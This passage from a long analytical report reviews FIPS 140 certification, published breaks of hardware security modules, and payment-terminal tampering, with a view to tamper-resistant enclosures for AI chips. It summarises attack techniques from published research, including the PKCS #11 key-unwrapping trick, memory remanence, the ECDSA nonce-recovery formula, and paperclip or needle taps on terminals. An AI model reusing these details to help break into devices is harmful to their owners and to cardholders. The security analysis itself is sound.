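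The wait now appears to be shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 products on 30 November 2026. Of the 13 waiting for a review to begin, nine had joined that stage less than five weeks earlier. The other four, all from SK hynix, had been there since 2025. NIST does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid, so an unpaid fee may explain their delay. Among the products under review, the oldest entry dated from 30 July. These dates suggest NIST's part now typically takes months, although a product that raises many questions can take longer.

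NIST is also issuing certificates faster. Judging by serial numbers, it issued about 180 in 2025 and about 490 in the first 11 months of 2026. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the process, but these counts alone do not show how much the project contributed to the increase.

The increase came as the older certificates were about to expire. NIST stopped accepting new products under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022, and its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. The move appears to have gone ahead. In April 2025, sec-certs listed certificate 4167, for a group of level 3 HSMs from DINAMO, as active, but by 4 December 2026 it was no longer among the 771 certificates on NIST's active list.

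Retirement did not itself make the products less secure, and NIST still allows agencies to buy and use them for existing systems. But a vendor that wants to sell the same HSM for a new federal system generally needs a new certificate.

### The missing grades between levels 3 and 4

Anderson traces the large gap between levels 3 and 4 to the standard's origins. IBM engineers including Weingart had proposed six grades of physical security. FIPS adopted the first three as levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as level 4, and left out the fourth and fifth.

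As a result, level 3 covers products of very different strength. Anderson handled a level 3 device whose potting he could scrape off with a Swiss army knife. Drilling, sandblasting and attacks on memory that retains its contents may also work at this level. A level 4 device is supposed to withstand attack by a well-funded organisation. Many of the better commercial products fall between the two levels, and engineers call them "level 3.5".

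A vendor gains little from improving a product within this gap. Suppose that one HSM has a lid switch and hard potting, while another adds a mesh over the top and sides but not the bottom. The second is harder to break into, but both can get only level 3. A buyer who compares certificates sees no difference, so the vendor may not recover the cost of the mesh. (The requirement for environmental protection or testing at level 3 does not solve this problem, because it applies to both products.)

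The missing grades also matter for AI chips. A partial mesh could stop some attackers and might be much easier to fit around a hot accelerator than a complete one, but it would earn no credit under FIPS 140.

### How many devices reach level 4?

In their 2025 report, the flexHEG designers counted four devices with level 4 physical security, from two makers. NIST's active list shows each product's name, maker, type and date but not its level, so getting a current total would require opening the individual certificates. Searching by overall level would miss products whose physical security grade is higher than their overall level.

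The list can still show whether familiar level 4 products have current certificates. It includes no HSM from IBM, the maker of the 4758. Two versions of IBM's newest model, the 4770, were still under review at the end of November 2026. Utimaco's CSe-Series HSM was also awaiting validation, and NIST's reviewers had sent the laboratory questions about it. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* promotes this HSM as suitable for places where nobody can guarantee physical security, while noting that level 4 validation is still in progress.

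Two products on the active list, the Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem and the ENFORCER R2, have predecessors with level 4 protection. Utimaco now makes the Atalla subsystem, which received a new certificate in March 2025. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the R2's predecessor, the R1, as having a "Level 4 enclosure" that erases its keys immediately after tampering. The names of the R1's four hardware versions match those of small Supermicro server boards, so the enclosure apparently held a small general-purpose computer.

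These two products and the three entries in the queue are only candidates, so they don't establish a new total. The 2025 count is no longer reliable for current certificates, because any device it included that had only a FIPS 140-2 certificate left the active list in September. The candidates still fit the count's broader finding that very few companies make such devices.

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, is also on the active list, with a certificate dated 28 July 2026. A certificate may cover only the chip's cryptographic functions, and levels 1 and 2 require no response to tampering, so the listing does not mean that Nvidia has sealed the chip inside a sensor mesh.

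### What a certificate leaves out

The cryptographic boundary determines which parts the laboratory evaluates. For Crypto4A's QASM, the boundary is the aluminium housing around the HSM. The company also sells a server that contains one QASM connected to four ordinary computers, which are outside the boundary. An attacker who takes over one of these computers might be able to send the HSM requests that look legitimate, and the enclosure would not detect anything. Vendors can also exclude parts inside the device, as Private Machines did with some components of the ENFORCER R1.

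The same problem arises when a company builds a product around a certified chip. AMD notes that the product's manufacturer has to provide the coatings and enclosures. A certificate for a guarantee processor would not cover the wires between it and the AI accelerator unless the boundary included both.

The tests cover the requirements in the standard, but attackers can use methods outside them. FIPS 140 has an area called "mitigation of other attacks" for protections beyond the usual list, but this is also marked "N/A" for the QASM. Even at level 4, physical protection does not make the software safe, and researchers later broke the level 4 IBM 4758 through its software.

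A certificate also does not estimate how much an attack would cost. NIST writes that the main goal in designing a security system is to make any attack cost more than it could gain. But a product passes or fails a level's requirements regardless of whether an attacker would need $10,000 or $10 million to defeat it. Some other schemes score attacks by the time, skill and equipment they need. A government deciding whether a rival could open thousands of AI chips would need a cost estimate, even though a pass might satisfy a buyer protecting a single PIN key.

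A FIPS certificate also doesn't cover reliability. NIST (2025) states on its certificates that nobody has performed a reliability test and that neither the US nor the Canadian government gives a warranty. If an enclosure could destroy the AI accelerator inside it, the owner would want to know how often the sensors misfire, which the certificate would not show.

Finally, a certificate applies only to a particular version of a product. Crypto4A warns that if any version number on a QASM differs from those in its security policy, the device is no longer a validated module. A customer that learns of a flaw may therefore have to choose between installing the fix immediately and keeping the certified version until NIST approves the new one.

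### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Laboratories can also miss flaws in the parts they evaluate. The best evidence comes from security chips made by the German company Infineon. Laboratories had certified them under Common Criteria, an international scheme that runs alongside FIPS. At the scheme's higher levels, experts try to break the product as part of the evaluation.

Matúš Nemec and colleagues published the first flaw, ROCA, in 2017. An RSA key, which can sign or encrypt messages, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone can know their product, but finding the primes from it should be infeasible. To generate primes quickly, Infineon's software chose only those of the form

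p = b·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and the software chooses a and b. Very few large primes have this form, so an attacker has far fewer possibilities to search. The researchers estimated that finding the primes of a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time. The attacker needed only the public part of the key and did not have to touch the chip.

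The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012. Some of these products also had FIPS 140-2 certificates, so the flaw is evidence about both certification schemes. It affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

EUCLEAK, published by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab in 2024, requires physical access. It concerns a widely used signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message, the chip chooses a new secret number k and calculates

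s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, n is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. An attacker who learns k for just one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

In Infineon's software, the time needed to divide by k depended on secret values. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts, and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. The recordings revealed enough about k to recover the private key. The equipment cost about €11,000. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

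The two attacks show that repeated evaluations can miss the same mistake when many products share a component. This matters for AI chips because a single design might go into millions of accelerators, and a flaw in it would affect all of them. Neither attack defeated a sensor mesh, so they do not show that level 4 enclosures are weak.

### Who wants a strict test?

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information need validated products, so a certificate gives a vendor access to a large market. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. A laboratory that finds too many problems may lose the vendor's next contract. The agency that would suffer from a poor evaluation usually has no part in choosing the laboratory.

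An agency's purchasing staff may also care more about following the rules than about physical security. If a contract requires level 3, a cheap level 3 product meets the requirement, and the staff can defend their choice if something goes wrong.

The programme has some protection against lax laboratories, since it requires accreditation and sets an exam for testers. Under Schaffer's test requirements, a laboratory cannot answer with only a yes or no. Vendors must also prove claims such as that their zeroization is fast enough. NIST's reviewers do question the reports. About 70 of the 172 products shown in the queue in November 2026 were at a stage where the laboratory or the programme was resolving comments. According to atsec, vendors can also no longer cite earlier approvals to justify failing to meet an updated expectation. But the reviewers mostly rely on the laboratory's account, and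 they may not notice an attack that the laboratory did not try.

The best defence of certification is that it provides a tested minimum. NIST warns in FIPS 140-3 that meeting the standard is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and the 2025 ISO edition contains a similar warning. But the tests still remove many bad products or force vendors to repair them. In an early survey, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half the products going through the programme. Without the tests, buyers would have had to find those flaws themselves or trust the vendors.

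Level 4 certification is good evidence that a device can detect intrusion from every direction and erase its keys, at least against the methods the laboratory tried. An AI-specific standard modelled on FIPS could offer the same assurance, but it would also need to test whether a chip stays disabled after its keys are erased, which FIPS does not require.

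## How have hardware security modules been broken?

Researchers have scraped HSMs open, recovered keys from memory that had lost power, and taken over certified modules just by sending them commands. Nobody has published a physical break of a module with level 4 protection. The published attacks on the strongest modules targeted their software, which a sensor mesh does not protect.

### Casings, potting and wires in epoxy

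Attackers could break into early HSMs by cutting through the side of the case, switching off the alarms during a service visit or scraping away the potting with a knife. In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn wrote that banks did not consider a dishonest service engineer a problem, because the banks kept the modules under observation and controlled service visits.

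IBM's µABYSS protected its circuitry with wires running through the epoxy. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov got past this kind of protection on a Vasco Digipass 270, a handheld device that generates login codes. He combined acid etching and masking to expose the chip while its battery was still running. The Digipass is not an HSM, but Anderson concludes in *Tamper Resistance* that anyone with decent laboratory technique can attack a live circuit protected this way.

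The result does not apply directly to the 4758. Its conductors and potting are chemically similar, so an acid that removes the potting would presumably damage the conductors too.

### Keys that stay in memory

An attacker who can read the memory after the alarm has cut its power does not need to defeat the sensors. In one security module that had used the same master keys for some years, the keys had burned into the static RAM. *Tamper Resistance* reports that about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values when the memory was powered up again.

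That was enough to recover the keys. A DES key, for example, has 56 bits. If six of them are wrong and the attacker does not know which six, there are about 32 million combinations to try, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Guessing the key without any recovered bits could take 2^56 attempts, or about 72 quadrillion.

Engineers realised by the 1980s that static RAM can hold its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a 2001 web page from the University of Cambridge, gives a longer estimate of many minutes for any temperature below −20 °C. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues used the same effect to recover encryption keys from ordinary PCs, whose main memory holds its contents for several seconds even without chilling.

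The better HSMs have temperature alarms, but their designers still have to know how long the memory takes to lose its data without power. Anderson warns that this time varies unpredictably, even within one product line. A module might pass a test with one batch of memory chips and fail with chips of the same make bought a year later. The chip's manufacturer has no reason to keep that time constant, since most customers do not care about it.

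Some attacks work by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced one such attack, EUCLEAK, on an Infineon chip. That chip is not an HSM, and IBM's 4758 HSM has shielding against such attacks.

### Opening an nShield without leaving a trace

In 2025 penetration testers got inside the outer box of Entrust's nShield Connect XC, a server appliance that holds the HSM on a card, but they did not reach the HSM itself. An intruder could remove the tamper label and all the screws without damaging the appliance, so GCVE (2025) classes the flaw as access to the interior "without leaving tamper evidence". The flaw also affected two related products.

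INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) describes a debugging connector that gave access to the board managing the chassis. Someone with physical access could make lasting changes to that board's firmware, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59694*. An intruder with elevated privileges could falsify tamper events, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*.

Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) stresses that the testers did not reach the card or its keys, and that no customer had reported a real attack. It adds that under FIPS 140 and other standards, customers are expected to install these HSMs in physically secure places. Entrust issued an update that stops intruders from using the front USB port as the testers did. The update presumably limits what an intruder can do inside the box, since software cannot make a label harder to peel off.

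An inspector who looked only at the label on one of these appliances could have missed the break-in. This matters for the flexHEG proposal, which could use tamper-evident enclosures to check past use of chips. But the attack takes hands-on time with each appliance, so it does not show that anyone could secretly open a large number of devices, the possibility Petrie and Aarne need to rule out.

### The attack on the IBM 4758

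Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the level 4 devices now on sale, but a footnote adds that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken". They cite the Cambridge website about the 4758, whose page on the device's physical protection, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, ends with "There's no known attack upon it." The source therefore doesn't support reading "broken" to mean that someone got through the enclosure.

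Most owners of a 4758 ran an IBM banking program on it called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which accepted commands from the host computer. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the host could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands. This software attack didn't require touching the enclosure, so the enclosure's sensors couldn't detect it.

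*Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (Bédrune and Campana, 2019) explains a simple attack of this kind on PKCS #11, a standard set of commands that many HSMs accept. Suppose an HSM may release a secret key only in encrypted form, for example as a backup. It also holds a second key that may be used both to encrypt other keys for export and to decrypt data. The attacker asks for a copy of the secret key encrypted under the second key, then asks the HSM to decrypt that copy as if it were ordinary data. The HSM allows both requests, and the second returns the secret key unencrypted.

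In another case, the HSM's commands let an attacker guess a long key in small pieces. In 2015 the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini reported that a logged-in user could extract keys from SafeNet's Luna HSMs. A 256-bit key is too long to guess, but the HSM would make short keys out of parts of it. If each short key has 16 bits, the attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses for each of the 16 pieces, or about a million in all. SafeNet disabled the commands by default. A researcher had presented the same type of attack at a conference 12 years earlier.

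Most of the 4758's flaws were similarly old. The module inherited them from older encryption devices with which it had to be compatible. Anderson says that most other modules were worse. It was hard to fix the modules permanently because Visa occasionally required new operations for its payment network, and these created new weaknesses in every maker's modules. Some HSMs now have a carefully controlled internal interface and a separate one for the industry's commands, and some banks put a firewall in front of the HSM.

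The 4758 also had a formally verified operating system, meaning one mathematically proved to meet its specification. The proof did not help, because the flaws were in the banking program running on it. A guarantee processor could have the same problem if its rules allow a series of operations that together produce a forbidden result. Petrie and Aarne list mistakes in specifying the rules among the threats to their design.

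### Exporting keys from the Luna CA3

In *Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (2004) examined the Luna CA3, a removable card that certification authorities widely used to store their own private keys. These authorities are organisations that vouch for other people's public keys. The Luna CA3 held a FIPS 140-1 level 3 certificate. One of the team's cards had stopped working, so they had little to lose by opening it. They were surprised to find no potting, only a red substance like glue. They removed the memory chips in a couple of minutes and copied the firmware.

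Understanding the firmware took far longer. It contained more than a thousand subroutines, and its listing was about 1,700 pages long. After several weeks the team had worked out what a couple of the subroutines did. They began giving the others names like FRED and JANE to make them easier to remember and discuss. They also used a logic analyser and an adapter costing about $100 to record the messages between working cards and the host computer.

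The CA3 could copy its keys to another CA3 as a backup. It first checked a certificate from the manufacturer, Chrysalis-ITS, to make sure that the other device was genuine. But the team found an undocumented command that loaded an alternative key for this check. This let them certify their own device as a genuine CA3 and receive the private keys unencrypted.

The attack needed authorisation from the card's security officer, so a thief could not have carried it out alone. (Anderson's chapter calls the alternative key "unauthenticated", but someone still had to log in as the security officer to load it.) But an owner who had promised not to copy the keys could have used the attack to copy them.

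The team learned how working cards behaved by taking apart a dead one. A tamper response that erased the dead card's keys would not have prevented this unless it also destroyed or concealed the firmware.

### Taking over the ProtectServer

Bédrune and Campana, of the cryptocurrency hardware company Ledger, attacked a more recent HSM without opening it. They did not name the product, but Anderson identifies it as the SafeNet ProtectServer, then sold by Gemalto. It was an epoxy-covered card with a FIPS 140-2 level 3 certificate. They assumed the attacker could run programs on the host computer but had no password for the HSM.

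Within a few weeks they had found several ways in. They automatically altered valid requests and watched for crashes, which revealed 14 vulnerabilities. One let them run their own code on the HSM without logging in. They then copied its encrypted storage and the storage key, and decrypted everything on another computer.

The card's tamper response would erase the memory holding its storage key if sensors detected someone moving or opening the card, but the attackers did neither. The same key protected every user's secrets, so one successful attack was enough to get them all.

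They could also replace the firmware. The card was supposed to accept only updates signed by the manufacturer, but it did not check whose certificate it was using. An attacker could install a backdoor that survived later updates, so the owner could no longer be sure what software the HSM was running. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, circulated a memo about the result, *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019).

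The manufacturer quickly corrected all the reported flaws, but when Bédrune and Campana published, an attacker could still reinstall an older version of the firmware and exploit the original flaw. Preventing this requires rollback protection, which stops a device from installing firmware older than its current version. An AI chip that accepts updates to its rules would need the same protection.

Much of the ProtectServer's software was old. Its Linux kernel dated from March 2009, and it lacked standard defences that make programming errors harder to exploit. Bédrune and Campana were more surprised that the card did not fully check the format of one common type of RSA signature, which could let an attacker forge signatures. They found this flaw with a freely available set of automated tests, although a FIPS laboratory had already examined the product.

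### A flaw in IBM's current modules

IBM still sells modules that run CCA. In February 2026 IBM disclosed that an unauthenticated user could exploit a flaw in CCA to run arbitrary commands with elevated privileges. The flaw affected the 4769 and the 4770, two successors to the 4758. IBM rated it exploitable over a network and gave it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The company released new firmware, which was the only remedy.

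IBM did not explain how the attack worked or whether it could extract keys, although it rated the effect on confidentiality as high. Two days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment attached to MITRE's *IBM Common Cryptographic Architecture Arbitrary Command Execution*. The nShield debugging flaw also scored 9.8, though exploiting it requires physical access, so these scores are a poor guide to the effort an attack takes.

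### Why has nobody published a physical break of a level 4 module?

One explanation is that the enclosures are very good. Anderson and his students tried hard to attack the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, but "We never figured out how to attack the hardware of the 4758," he writes in *Tamper Resistance*. His group was well suited to the task because it included people with backgrounds in physics, mathematics, software and banking, and friendly manufacturers gave it their competitors' products to break. IBM had also published much of the design, so the module did not depend on secrecy alone.

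Anderson describes the later 4765 as not hugely changed from the 4758, apart from fixes to some of the bugs his group had found. A physical weakness in the 4758 might therefore have survived into its successors, and researchers have had more than two decades to find one. He concludes that the best modules used by banks and governments withstand all known types of physical attack.

The less reassuring explanation is that hardly anyone has tried to break HSMs. Bédrune and Campana found little published research on HSM security, and most of it concerned PKCS #11. Tens of thousands of HSMs are in use, compared with billions of single-chip devices such as smartcards, so fewer people can experiment on one.

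Experiments on HSMs are also expensive. Anderson and Kuhn reported in *Tamper Resistance* (1996) that reverse engineering a chip usually used up about six copies. Six smartcards are affordable, but Anderson says that banks "pay top dollar" for secure HSMs. Bond and colleagues opened their Luna only because it had already failed. Someone attacking a level 4 enclosure might ruin several modules before learning how to get through, and might still have nothing worth publishing.

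Software attacks have been a better use of researchers' time than physical ones. Bédrune and Campana obtained every secret in an HSM in a few weeks without damaging it, so they had no reason to drill into it. Criminals would presumably prefer software attacks too. If designers of an AI chip enclosure managed to remove the software flaws, attackers would have more reason to work on the physical barrier, which would be tested harder than those of HSMs have been so far.

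Governments may also know of attacks that they keep secret. Anderson and Kuhn describe a Sandia National Laboratories method, declassified shortly before they wrote, that uses an infrared laser to read the state of individual transistors through the back of a chip. They also report a vulnerability in a processor that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available". Governments can keep good defences secret too. The US military widely used protective chip coatings that were not generally available, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced protection than commercial products.

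The lack of a published break is therefore better evidence about university laboratories than about states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially gives a 50% chance that a good university laboratory could get through the 4758. If it could, five years of work would have had perhaps a 50% chance of finding the way in. The failure of those five years then lowers the probability from 50% to 33%:

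0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.33

For a state, the starting estimate might also be 50%, but a state that succeeded would almost certainly keep quiet. If the public had only a 5% chance of hearing about it, the lack of news lowers the probability from 50% to just 49%:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 0.49

Different starting numbers would give different answers, but the second estimate will barely change as long as states rarely reveal what they can break. Better evidence would have to come from a well-funded team allowed to destroy as many modules as it needs and publish whatever it finds.

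## What do payment terminals show about cheap enclosures made by the million?

Payment terminals are small tamper-responding devices sold cheaply in large numbers. They sit on shop counters, while a bank can keep its HSMs in a locked room. Enclosures for AI chips would also be mass-produced and sit in other people's buildings, so in some ways terminals are a closer comparison than HSMs. In 2008 a team in Cambridge used a paperclip and a needle to record card details and PINs from two certified terminals. Most of the sensors worked as intended, but they did not protect the wire that carried the data.

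### What a terminal protects, and from whom

When a customer pays with a chip card, the card sends its details to the terminal and the customer types a PIN. In the British system of the time, the terminal passed the PIN to the card, which checked it. A terminal may also hold keys that encrypt its messages to the bank.

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) points out that merchants and their staff can handle payment terminals freely. Some customers also get enough time with one to tamper with it, and fraudsters have posed as service engineers. Designers therefore have to assume that nobody is guarding the terminal.

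The merchant chooses the terminal from a list that the banks approve, but the cardholder suffers if it leaks data. European banks also routinely accused defrauded customers of negligence. Merchants and banks therefore had little reason to pay more for a terminal that protected customers better. Makers could keep the cost of sensors down by building them into parts that the terminal needed anyway. In one terminal the Cambridge team studied, the sensor mesh was an extra layer of the circuit board.

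### A paperclip and a needle

The team bought two Ingenico i3300s and two Dione Xtremes online for less than $20 each, to take one of each apart and attack the other. Both models were among the most widely used terminals in Britain, and Visa had approved them. Visa's rules required a terminal to meet one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing bug had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, take more than ten hours, or be certain to trigger detection. The team concluded that neither terminal met any of the four.

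The Ingenico had plenty of tamper sensors. Opening its plastic case released a switch, and removing the keypad panel broke four electrical contacts. A ring connected to the battery surrounded each contact, presumably so that injecting a conductive liquid would set off the alarm. The mesh layer in the circuit board detected drilling from behind, and a second, coarser mesh covered the potted processor.

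But the back of the terminal had a compartment for optional expansion cards, which users could open without triggering the tamper protection. The team pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's plastic wall and into a 1 mm hole in the circuit board, where it could pick up the signal between the customer's bank card and the terminal. The designers had made such holes to position sockets that none of the terminals contained. The paperclip left no marks on the outside, and the compartment had enough room to hide a small recorder.

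The Dione had no such compartment, but it had no sensors to detect drilling from behind. The team drilled a hole 0.8 mm wide and inserted a 4 cm needle into a connector that carried the same signal. A wire could then run from the back of the terminal to a recorder under the shop counter.

The signal was useful to an attacker because the card and the terminal did not encrypt it. It contained the PIN and a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip, which is enough to make a fake card for cash machines that don't read chips. British banks could have issued cards that accepted an encrypted PIN, but they chose simpler ones and saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts, or about $70 million in all.

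*PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, estimates that, besides a paperclip, the attacker needed some experience in digital design and a couple of hundred pounds' worth of recording and analysis equipment. That cost is still far below $25,000. The team also repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

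Both terminals protected their cryptographic keys fairly well. An industry insider told the team that the engineers of a closely related product had met or exceeded good practice on each component, but nobody had explained how their component fitted into the security of the whole system. The specifications were little help, with 2,852 pages of core and test documents for the payment system and another 810 pages from Visa.

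Drimer and colleagues suggest that the designers of such a system write a short architecture document listing each piece of valuable data, every boundary the data crosses, and what protects it at each crossing. For the PIN, this would have exposed the gap in protection between the terminal and the card. The team also described an attack that no sensor inside the case could prevent, using a thin flexible circuit, which they had not built, that sits in the card slot and transmits whatever passes through it.

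### How the makers and certifiers replied

The team sent a draft of their paper to the makers and certifiers in November 2007. Ingenico never answered their questions. Visa downloaded the draft but did not acknowledge it. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred the team to the certifiers.

APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved the Ingenico terminal. It denied that the evaluation was defective and said tampering was harder than the team described and criminals had easier methods. It also refused to withdraw the terminals or name the laboratory that had tested the Ingenico.

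APACS and the banks used the label "Common Criteria Evaluated" for terminals such as the Ingenico. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the Common Criteria scheme in the UK, explained that "evaluated" did not mean "certified". A laboratory had used the scheme's methods and written a secret report for APACS, but no official certification body had supervised the evaluation. GCHQ didn't object to the wording.

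The failure is therefore weaker evidence about official Common Criteria certificates than the label suggests, but it does show that a customer could easily mistake an industry approval for an official one. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of evaluation, to anyone who found a flaw in an evaluated product. A careless laboratory would then cost its regulator money.

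### Scoring an attack

Visa's old rule measured attacks by their cost, but the payment industry now scores them in points. Its rules for terminals, known as PTS (PIN Transaction Security), come from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies set up. The council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) starts from the premise that enough time and effort will defeat virtually any physical barrier. For each kind of attack, it therefore sets a minimum attack potential, which is a score for the effort required, and a separate minimum for the effort of carrying out the attack once someone has worked out how.

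| What the attacker does | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in to get the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Plants a bug in the keypad to record PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Gets into the chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Changes the screen to trick customers into revealing PINs | 18 | 9 |
| Reads magnetic strip data | 16 | 8 |

Cryptographic keys still get the strongest protection and the card reader gets much less, as in the 2008 terminals. But the rules also cover the gaps the Cambridge team exploited. The card slot must not have room for a foreign object alongside a card, and a PIN must be encrypted if it passes through an unprotected part of the terminal.

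Common Criteria evaluations of HSMs and similar devices use the same approach. The EU's cybersecurity agency publishes the full scoring tables in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (ENISA, 2025). The European Commission had not yet formally adopted this version when it was published. Evaluators score six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to samples, equipment, and the window of opportunity, which is how long the attacker needs with the device while at risk of being caught.

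They score each factor twice. "Identification" covers finding the attack, demonstrating it and writing step-by-step instructions. "Exploitation" covers a different attacker following those instructions on another device. The final score is the sum of the two.

In the table, for example, the Ingenico attack is assumed to have taken "proficient" attackers, one step below expert, between a week and a month to find.

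| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 3 | Less than an hour | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 1 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Two functional terminals | 3 | One terminal in use in a shop | 4 |
| Equipment | Digital oscilloscope | 3 | Paperclip, wire and simple recorder | 2 |
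| Window of opportunity | No risk of being caught | 0 | Less than an hour in the shop | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 8 |

The total of 18 falls in ENISA's "Enhanced-Basic" band, which runs from 16 to 24.5. The top band, "High", starts at 35. If the attackers were experts who needed more than a month, the score would rise to 23, still in the same band as 18.

These points don't correspond exactly to the PTS minimums, because the payment industry has its own scoring table. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), on which ENISA based its document, also refers evaluators of payment terminals to a separate guide from 2011.

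### How scoring differs from a list of mechanisms

Unlike FIPS 140, attack scoring lets the designer choose the protections, and the evaluator measures how hard they are to defeat. This can reward improvements that fall between FIPS levels 3 and 4, but only if they make the easiest attack harder, so a partial mesh that an attacker can easily go around adds nothing to the score.

Scoring also separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it, which matters when a maker sells thousands of identical devices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding an attack on an AI accelerator costs $2 million and repeating it costs $1,000 per chip. Opening one chip costs $2,001,000. Opening 10,000 costs $1,200 each:

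$2,000,000 / 10,000 + $1,000 = $1,200

ENISA's total may be the same for an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat as for one that is easy to find but hard to repeat. PTS partly fixes this by setting a separate minimum for carrying out the attack. A standard for AI chips would need a high minimum of this kind, because how hard an attack is to repeat largely determines how many chips an attacker can open.

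The scales also stop too low to describe a large, patient attacker. Any attack that takes more than a month gets the same points for time, whether it takes six weeks or three years, and any attack that uses more than ten samples gets the same points for samples.

The score's main weakness is that it depends on the evaluator finding the easiest attack. Visa's $25,000 rule already measured effort, yet the two terminals passed it. An evaluator who overlooked the holes in the Ingenico's circuit board would have scored a harder attack and approved the terminal. A FIPS-style list at least guarantees that certain protections are present, so a standard for AI chips could reasonably use both methods.

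### Debug ports and malicious software

In 2025 the security researcher Stefan Gloor found a way into the Yomani XR, a payment terminal made by Worldline, without getting past its tamper sensors. A debug port reachable from outside gave him control of the processor that handled networking. This did not expose card data, which the terminal kept on a separate, protected processor.

The designers had left a serious hole, but their boundary enclosed the right data. The Ingenico i3300 had a better-protected case than the Dione, but it still leaked card data because its boundary was in the wrong place.

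Not every terminal has this separation. EPAM's *‘Millions’ Of Payment Terminals Are Vulnerable To Credit Card Theft Hacks* describes flaws in Verifone and Ingenico terminals that researchers presented in 2020. Default passwords opened a service menu, from which an attacker could install malware. The terminals encrypted card data on the same system that the malware controlled, so the encryption gave no protection. The security company SRLabs took over another terminal, a recent model that was still vulnerable to an attack public since 2020. An attacker could then intercept all the card data it processed.

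In *Point of Fail*, Bongiorni describes going from a photo of a payment terminal in a shop to full control of one, both through a debug connection and over the network. His account appears on the blog of a seller of hacking tools. Full control of one processor does not by itself give access to card data.

The industry's rules have moved in the same direction as these attacks. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025), written for New Zealand's payments body, finds that the physical requirements changed little between versions 3 and 6. Most new rules concerned software, updates and the supply chain, and the risks they addressed included debug ports. Grant Thornton infers that modern terminals resist physical tampering better than old ones. That may be true, but the firm only compared the rules and did not test any terminals.

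Version 7, published in May 2025, relaxes one physical rule. According to *Just Published* (Malone, 2025), a terminal may now keep certain keys after tampering if extracting them would require destroying the part of the chip that uses them. The terminal must also use forward secrecy, so that stealing a current key does not expose data encrypted earlier. The chip now provides some of the protection that the enclosure used to provide. An AI accelerator might protect its signing key in a similar way.

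Terminals also stay in use long after certification. Ingenico's *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026) says that approvals last about 10 to 12 years and that version 6 approvals remain valid until April 2032. Attackers can therefore work on a design for a decade. Partly for this reason, firmware approvals under version 6 expire after three years, but the case and sensors stay the same.

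### Tampering in shops and on the way to them

In 2006 Shell withdrew chip card terminals from its British fuel stations after a fraud involving tampering, and went back to magnetic strips for some months. The maker, Trintech, sold its terminal business the same year. When the Cambridge team published their study, defendants in two criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums in attacks that the team linked to tampered terminals. APACS said that very few terminals had been compromised and that banks had caught the frauds quickly. Both accounts could be accurate, because one terminal can record thousands of cards.

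Criminals can also tamper with a terminal before it reaches the merchant. In October 2008 Joel Brenner, then head of US counterintelligence, told the *Daily Telegraph* that a gang had tampered with hundreds of terminals in China, during manufacture or soon afterwards. The terminals reportedly sent card details to Pakistan over mobile phone networks. Brenner's claim is weaker evidence than a published examination of the terminals would be, but the method is plausible because a tamper sensor can't detect a bug installed before the maker switched the sensor on.

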